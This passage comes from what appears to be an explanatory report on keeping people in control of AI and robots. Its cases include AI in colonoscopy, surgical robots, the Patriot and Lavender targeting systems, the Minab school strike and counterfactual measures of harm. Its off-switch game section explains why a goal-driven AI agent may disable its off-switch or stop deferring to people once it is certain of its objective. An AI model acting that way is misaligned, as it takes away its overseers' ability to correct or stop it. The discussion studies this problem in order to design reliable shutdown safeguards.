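Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. All of them had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the team told The Hospitalist.

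This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

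| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The inexperienced doctors' average was higher in the last phase, after they lost the AI, than in the first, but this was because the three who had found polyps least often at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

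The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error extends from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, and the Polish study found a fall of six. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, reports that training with AI improved later performance. So the evidence that AI assistance erodes skills is mixed. In all these studies, though, the doctors kept handling the instrument themselves. A robot that clips and cuts without help would deprive surgeons of much more practice.

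### Are people and AI better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding the AI usually improved the result when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

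This is evidence against the idea that any human supervisor makes a good robot safer. But most of the experiments measured average performance, while an override is meant to prevent rare disasters. A supervisor who slightly lowers the average quality of an operation could still save lives by stopping the few cuts that would kill. The experiments also varied a great deal. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, which found possible benefits on some tasks and considerable uncertainty overall.

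The results suggest that designers should let supervisors make the decisions for which they have information the machine lacks. The kidney robot's supervisors could easily see when its software had confused the background with the kidney. They had no comparable advantage in judging where healthy tissue hid the edge of the tumour.

### The off-switch game

An override also works only if the machine doesn't block it. Cutting the power stops a robot arm whatever its software does. But an AI agent that pursues a goal and can change its own controls may have a reason to disable its off-switch because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

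*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can have a reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what people want. In the paper's model, a robot can take an action worth U to a person. It aims to maximise this value but doesn't know it exactly. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

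Suppose an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −100. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 4.5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100). If it waits for a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value rises by 5 to 9.5 (0.95 × 10). This gain is the option value from the forest example, except that here the information comes from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if the action could turn out either good or bad.

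Real people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth:

9.5 × (1 − e) − 5 × e = 9.5 − 14.5e

This exceeds 4.5 only if e is below about 34%. The override inequality gives the same threshold, with p = 0.05, L = 100 and K = 10. By the same inequality, if the robot improved until only one action in 1,000 was bad, it would gain from deferring to a person only if that person was wrong less than about 1% of the time.

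Whether a robot defers to a person depends on how uncertain it is about its own action and on its estimate of the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off-switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But a robot could wrongly estimate that a competent surgeon is as unreliable as the toddler. If it is certain that its action is good, it has no reason to accept a veto from anyone who might err, and a learned component can be wrong even when it is certain.

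Several later papers question how far the result extends:

- Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.
- In the original game, the person knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes avoid being switched off, because it may know something the person doesn't. A surgical robot might detect bleeding that the surgeon can't see, for instance.
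- Ryan Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a programming error in the robot's model of human preferences can remove its reason to obey. Carey recommends shutdown methods that depend on one small, verified module being correct, which is also the case for a simple runtime monitor.

A related problem, known as fully updated deference, is that the robot's uncertainty may not last. Once it has learned everything it can from people's behaviour, it learns nothing new when they object again, and it will act on its own estimate even if that estimate is wrong. The off-switch game therefore shows why designers should avoid making an agent too certain of its objective, but it doesn't replace a switch that works regardless of what the agent calculates. A surgical robot, for example, can have a power cut-off that its learned components cannot control.

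### Other reasons to keep a person in control

The override inequality counts only the harm to the patient on the operating table, but a surgeon who catches a failure may also protect other patients. Suppose a faulty update makes every robot in a fleet of 10,000 misplace its clips, and each robot operates once that day. If surgeons notice in the first few operations and the manufacturer halts the fleet after 100 failures, they spare the other 9,900 patients. An override can therefore be worth having even if it does slightly more harm than good on ordinary days. Hospitals would still need surgeons who could finish the operations under way when the fleet is halted.

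Accountability is another reason to give a human the final decision. A surgeon who approves a cut can explain the decision to the patient, and the hospital can discipline or retrain one who approves cuts carelessly. People who can be held accountable may also take more care.

Holding a supervisor responsible is fair only if the supervisor could have prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human in an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest operator.

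The aftermath of the Tempe crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had some control, since an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had decided how the car would brake, when it would warn her and whether anyone would sit beside her. Blaming only her would leave those decisions unexamined.

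An override may also make patients more willing to accept a robot. Bainbridge expected the public to reject high-risk systems with no human involvement. If patients would otherwise refuse a robot that harms people less often than a surgeon does, a supervisor who does little in the operating theatre could still improve their health by reassuring them. This justification is weak if the reassurance is false. A patient who agrees to surgery because a surgeon "can step in at any time" should know whether the surgeon could stop a bad cut.

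### What makes an override work

Designers can give people time to intervene by slowing the machine or making it wait. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) recommends limiting how fast AI agents can act on computer systems and how much they can change at once, with tighter limits on actions that are hard to reverse. A surgical robot could move slowly near the main bile duct and quickly elsewhere. The IET also warns against asking people to approve everything, because approval then becomes routine. A surgeon who has approved 100 harmless movements may pay less attention to the cut that follows, and military operators who approve long lists of targets could face the same problem.

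The supervisor also needs information that doesn't come from the component being checked. If a robot outlines the duct it intends to cut, a surgeon who sees only that image may miss its mistake. The surgeon could mark the duct before seeing the robot's choice, and the robot would proceed only if the two agreed. A review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, recommends this kind of independent first assessment. Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each AI output, according to the Radiological Society of North America. This would help only if the probabilities were lower when the AI was wrong.

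Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A robot arm that pushes harder against a sticking joint may look normal until it slips. The arm should report the extra force early, so that the surgeon has time to respond.

Supervisors need to do some of the work themselves to keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so operators should practise general strategies as well as responses to known faults. The sepsis review recommends simulations in which the AI deliberately gives wrong advice.

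Supervisors need the authority to act on their doubts. If a hospital criticises surgeons for every operation they delay, the surgeons will hesitate to stop the robot. Managers should expect some mistaken stops and protect the people who make them, as the aircraft carrier's officers did when they rewarded the sailor who reported a lost tool. Managers also need to check that supervisors are paying attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

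The hospital should test the whole handover, including the surgeons. It could plant faulty plans among good ones and record how many faulty plans surgeons catch, how many good plans they reject, and how long each response takes. If surgeons catch all of 30 planted faults, the hospital can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of such faults under the test conditions. But surgeons who expect a fault in every tenth plan will watch more closely than they do in normal use. If only one test plan in 1,000 were faulty, surgeons would need to review about 30,000 plans to encounter 30 faults.

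Airports project images of fake weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage, so screeners see threats more often and the airport learns how many they miss. A surgical robot could likewise show the surgeon an occasional faulty plan and refuse to carry it out even if the surgeon approved it. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it, so the surgeon should learn immediately that the fault was planted. The hospital also has to rehearse a physical takeover, in which the surgeon removes the robot's instruments and controls simulated bleeding. If takeover at any stage of the operation regularly takes longer than a patient could survive, the manufacturer can't count it as a safeguard for that stage.

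## Human control over weapons

Unlike a surgical robot, a weapon can kill someone and still have worked as intended. A weapon fails when it attacks people or objects that its operators did not mean to attack. The victims may be civilians or friendly soldiers, and during a standoff one mistaken attack could start a war.

Test results are weaker evidence of reliability for a weapon than for a surgical robot, because in war the enemy tries to make the weapon fail by hacking it, sending it false signals or exploiting predictable behaviour. Suppose a weapon passes 3,000 realistic tests, which puts an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If the enemy then discovers the one situation in 1,000 that fools the weapon, it can create that situation every day, and the weapon could fail far more often than 0.1% of the time.

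Shutting down a weapon system can also be dangerous. If an air defence battery shuts down while missiles are on their way, the people it protects may die. Its operators have to weigh the risk of firing on friendly forces against the risk of letting an enemy attack through, sometimes in less than a minute.

### Damage before anyone can stop it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sets aside whether autonomous weapons are legal or moral and considers only whether they are safe. He assumes that the weapon usually works, and concentrates on its "damage potential", the harm it could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, speed, range and ammunition, and on how long the person takes to intervene. For a single weapon, a rough estimate is:

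wrong engagements = engagements per minute × error rate × minutes to stop

The error rate here is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target once the weapon begins to fail. Suppose an air defence battery carries 16 missiles, and a fault makes half of its engagements hit the wrong target.

| Human role | Engagements per minute | Minutes to stop | Missiles fired | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
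| In the loop, approves each shot | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| On the loop, notices quickly | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| On the loop, notices slowly | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Out of the loop | 4 | No one can stop it | 16 | 8 |

A supervisor who takes three minutes to recognise the fault prevents only two of the eight wrong engagements. Requiring approval for each shot prevents seven, but the battery then fires only two missiles in four minutes, which could be far too few in a real attack.

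Identical weapons can also share a fault. If it occurred in 50 unsupervised batteries at once, they could make 400 wrong engagements. Scharre points out that people make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. For a shared fault to occur in many weapons at once, something must trigger it in all of them, and an enemy who had found such a trigger would have good reason to use it widely.

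Scharre compares four weapons for destroying enemy radars, two of them hypothetical. He supposes that all four use the same sensor and software, which begin to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who selects the target | Time to search | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, who launches it at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
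| Harpy, a flying munition that searches a wide area | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Drone that asks for approval (hypothetical) | A person, from the radars it finds | Hours | 1 before the person can refuse further attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow |

The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one target, but the Harpy has far more time and space to find a wrong one. The people who launch it also know less about what they are attacking. They can judge whether it is acceptable to destroy radars in a region, but they don't know whether a particular radar stands next to a block of flats. Sending the fully autonomous drone on patrol before a war would be even riskier, because it could fire the first shot.

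A person who can still intervene may notice what the planners missed. In April 1999, a US aircrew was steering a missile by its camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer guiding the missile diverted it to an empty field.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members.

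The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. As it began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification system should have answered the battery's electronic query, but it had probably lost power without warning the crew. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could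 reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Suppose a hit on the battery would have killed ten soldiers and the crew had no time for a second look. Firing at a track that might be a two-man aircraft would then reduce expected deaths only if the chance of a real missile was above one in six. A crew who knew how many friendly aircraft were nearby would have had reason to doubt that the chance was that high.

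After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a launch. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The new safeguard depended on people knowing what "ready" would do, and *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the officer either did not know about the automatic mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

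The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the training of operators to trust the software. It found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not a war with nine ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 flights, but these made up 18% of their 11 engagements. The classifier example shows the same problem with rare targets. The board also noted that the main identification system had performed poorly in many exercises and that nobody had fixed it.

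The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley, a psychologist who led the Army's study of Patriot operators after the accidents, doubts that this is enough. He had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s and warned in 1992 that the Army was relying too heavily on the automatic mode, but the Army went on to reduce crews' training and experience. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so bad at supervising machines for long periods.

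The article *Machine Failing* (2024) examines how the way armed forces buy and develop software can contribute to later military accidents. Its cases include the Patriot shootdowns and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

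Operators stopped the Patriots before they shot down more aircraft. Scharre argues that an unsupervised version could have repeated the Tornado mistake many times. After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission. The restriction protected friendly aircraft, but it could have left troops undefended if Iraq had launched more missiles.

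### Lavender

Operators can also approve targets without enough time to check them. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army had approved its use after checking a sample and finding about 90% of the markings correct. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

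If Lavender was wrong about a tenth of the 37,000 people it marked, it marked about 3,700 people by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours. But an officer who checked only that a target was male would miss nearly every mistake about a man, such as one who had the same name as a militant, and adding more officers to do the same check would not have solved this problem.

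The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. So both sides agree that intelligence staff used Lavender. The claims about the error rate and the 20-second reviews come from anonymous officers, and the army has not published records that would let outsiders check them.

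### The Minab school strike

The United States also used AI to help select targets in its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to combine satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence. Much of the work of preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours.

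At 1,000 targets a day, a 1% error rate would mean ten wrong targets on the first day. If commanders took six hours to discover an error in their data, their forces would strike about 250 more targets in the meantime. These figures are hypothetical, because the United States has not published an error rate for the campaign.

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The US government at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

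Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field. An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

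Some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for ways to reduce civilian harm, and none of their members reviewed the site.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reports do not show that AI independently decided to attack the school. Central Command head Admiral Brad Cooper said that people made the final targeting decisions. But if those people relied on the same database as the Maven software, their approval gave little protection against an error in it. The incorrect entry could have led to the same strike without AI. Maven may have made the strike more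 likely by giving staff less time to check the entry and a reason to assume that the software had already checked it.

A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

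### Drones without a human link

In Ukraine, radio jamming gives both armies a reason to build drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator. In the simpler design, the operator selects a vehicle on a screen and the drone keeps following it when the link breaks. The operator has chosen the target but can no longer call off the attack. A more autonomous drone searches an area and selects a target by itself, as the Harpy does. A report of an attack "without a human link" could refer to either design.

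In 2023, *New Scientist* reported, citing the manufacturer, that Ukraine had used Saker Scout drones in this second way on a small scale. Such claims are hard to verify without the drone's software or records, because a burnt-out tank looks the same whether a person or a program selected it. By November 2026, activists said that drones capable of attacking independently had been used in a few places but not widely, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

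### The law of war

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules matter most here.

| Rule | What it requires | Why it is hard for an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects | A soldier trying to surrender may look much like one about to shoot |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The advantage depends on the wider battle, which the weapon may know nothing about |
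| Precautions | Do everything feasible to check the target, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful | Nobody can cancel an attack after losing contact with the weapon |

These rules bind the people who plan and order an attack, so a commander can't shift the duty to a machine. A commander might comply by using an autonomous weapon only where civilians are absent, since the same weapon could be unlawful in a town. Scharre thinks militaries could already use such weapons lawfully in some cases, such as against military vehicles away from civilians.

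The law requires the people responsible to take feasible precautions with the time and information they have, but it does not set a maximum error rate. Under that standard, the Minab strike is hard to excuse as a rare error if the reports are accurate, because the school was visible in commercial satellite images and an analyst had noted changes to the site seven years earlier.

### What the Pentagon requires

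The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

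A person may therefore exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon, without approving each target. The directive also requires realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts. Weapons must stop or ask for instructions if they can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some, such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks.

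The word "appropriate" is flexible enough to cover both a missile-defence gun and a bomber, but it makes compliance hard to judge. Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined an earlier requirement for "positive human control" over air defence, and that in practice it could mean little more than having somebody sit at the controls.

The Pentagon has also struggled to carry out its own plans for responsible AI. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy were incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and a working council on responsible AI had not met between late 2024 and August 2025.

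The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent the rest. But uncertainty about monitoring is worrying, because rare failures may appear only when a system is in use.

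The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fill the posts and give the council a charter, but had not carried them out by 22 October. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had argued in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Reliability was also an issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough for them. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on using the models for all lawful purposes. Their statements differed more over who should decide how to use the models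 than over what the models could do.

### The case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. A frightened soldier who sees someone holding a long object may shoot, because waiting to find out whether it is a rifle could be fatal. A robot can wait, since losing it costs only money. It also doesn't get angry or want revenge. Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

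People also tend to see what they expect. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, covers that disaster, the Patriot accidents and the shooting down of two more airliners, in 2014 and 2020. Arkin doesn't claim that today's robots would do better than people, but he thinks future ones could, and that banning them now might lead to more civilian deaths.

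This is a strong argument against assuming that a human decision is a safe one. But a remotely controlled robot offers most of the advantage Arkin sees in not having to fear for one's life, because its operator sits far from danger. Fear also doesn't explain the Minab strike, in which the main problem seems to have been wrong data. The argument is hard to test without published error rates for soldiers and weapons in similar conditions.

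A country that requires human approval before its weapons fire may lose to one that doesn't. A drone that needs a radio link is useless when the enemy jams the link. Approval can also take too long. If ten missiles will arrive within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only four. Scharre compares this to chess, where a person working with a computer could beat the computer alone in a slow game but could make it play worse in a very fast one.

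Defence against rockets doesn't always require removing the human operator. The American C-RAM system, which protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, tracks the incoming round and automatically marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, but an operator still checks each target before the system fires. The argument for removing the operator to save time is strongest when even this check would take too long and the target is a missile with nobody on board. It is much weaker for attacks on buildings. The staff who prepared the Iranian targets were short of time because their own government had ordered an overwhelming assault, according to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and not because an attack from those buildings was imminent.

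### The case against

Opponents of autonomous weapons argue that nobody can predict how complex weapons will behave in every situation, especially when they meet an enemy's weapons. In May 2010, trading programs helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by nearly 10% within minutes. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but Scharre points out that no outside authority can suspend a war. If one country's drones fired on another's by mistake, both sides' weapons might respond before anyone understood what had happened.

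A person can also doubt a machine's report because it makes no sense. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the Americans would begin a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected by clouds for launches. An automated system would have followed its programmers' instructions, and they had not foreseen the reflections. Petrov's decision shows that removing the person from an irreversible decision can remove a safeguard, though it doesn't show that people usually get such judgements right. The crew that shot down the Iranian airliner got theirs wrong.

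The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it may be unfair to blame anyone when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The commander did not choose the target, the programmers may have warned that the weapon could err, and nobody can punish a machine. A common reply is that the commander is responsible for launching the weapon, just as for launching a missile. That works if the commander knew, or should have known, that the weapon might fail in those conditions, but less well if nobody could have foreseen the failure. The competing accounts of the Minab strike suggest that responsibility can be just as unclear when people make the final decision.

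Some critics would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake, because a machine that matches someone to a profile treats that person as data. Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a decision to kill should rest with a person who can understand what it means to take a life and can choose mercy.

Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that artillery also kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and that a civilian would probably rather survive because a machine was accurate than die because a human made a mistake. But the officer who orders the shelling can think about the people it might kill and decide against it. Better accuracy data could not settle how much that matters compared with lives saved, because the disagreement is moral. The objection about dignity applies only to weapons aimed at people, since shooting down an unmanned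 missile doesn't violate anyone's dignity.

### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Many governments and campaigners want a treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control" over weapons, but they have not agreed on a definition. At a minimum, the person in control would have to know what the weapon is likely to attack and when it may fail. They would also need time, independent information and the authority to refuse. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide but hardly any independent information. The officers who described Lavender could refuse a target, but by their account they spent only seconds on each one.

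The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict all others, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A defensive system that fires only at incoming rockets could remain legal under these rules, but a drone that hunts for individual soldiers would be banned.

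Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years working out an international instrument, but did not agree that it would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

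Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997, but the states with the most advanced weapons might not join. Any treaty would also be hard to enforce, because a software update could let a drone that needs an operator's approval select its own targets.

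## Minimising harm

The third principle, harm minimisation, is for cases where every available action could hurt someone and reversibility and human override don't settle what a machine should do. To apply it, designers first have to decide what counts as harm, because the action with the best average result may not harm the fewest people.

### What counts as harm

On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this definition into a formula that a machine can use. Its main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

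| Per 100 patients | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments save 80 patients in 100, but the risky one kills ten who would have recovered by themselves. If U is how well off the patient ends up, and the default is the action used for comparison (here, no treatment), then:

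Harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(action))

Benefit is the same formula with the two terms swapped. An action's average advantage over the default always equals its benefit minus its harm, so both treatments score 30. A machine that maximises the average result has no reason to prefer the mild one. Richens and colleagues therefore give harm extra weight:

Score = benefit − (1 + λ) × harm

With λ = 1, the mild treatment scores 30 and the risky one 20. The extra weight can also matter when no two options tie. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced harm by 90% and the drug's average effect by only 2%.

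Richens and colleagues also proved a general theorem about objectives that a machine can calculate from actions, circumstances and outcomes alone. If people care about outcomes and not just about which action the machine takes, then for any such objective there is some change in conditions after which maximising it can cause needless harm, even if the machine retrains. Harm is needless if another action would do at least as well on average and harm people less.

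The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that it is likely. If the objective is the patients' own average welfare, needless harm can occur only when two actions tie for the best average, and a designer could break ties in favour of the less harmful one. The result is more worrying for substitute objectives. For example, an objective that penalises variable results selects safer doses of aripiprazole. But if untreated patients' symptoms began to vary widely and the drug steadied them, the same objective would select a dose that did more harm and relieved symptoms less.

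### Disputes about the definition

Nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with and without a treatment. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, explain that even a randomised trial can therefore only put bounds on the share of people harmed. In the example, a trial would find that 80% of patients survive with either treatment and 50% survive without one. From these figures alone, either treatment could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20 patients in 100. The table's figure of ten assumes that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering untreated. Doctors need to know how the treatments work to tell them apart.

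The same limit applies to a robot that operates on kidney cancer. If the robot left cancer behind in 4% of operations and surgeons did so in 5.5%, the robot could still do worse than a surgeon for anywhere from 0 to 4% of patients.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) argue in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that an action can harm people who would have been no better off without it. On their account, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default level of welfare. In their example, a military drone has to choose between two neighbouring camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, so by a simple comparison with what would have happened otherwise, the bomb did not harm them. On the paper's account it did, because the rebels never carried out their attack and, if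 that fact is held fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bomb.

Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by leaving the bomb's effect on the rebels out of the comparison. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom over which effects to leave out. They also object to using "no treatment" as the default, since a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), they compare every option with every other and conclude that the mild treatment harms 16% of patients and the risky one 20%. The 16% are patients who die after the mild treatment but would have survived the risky one.

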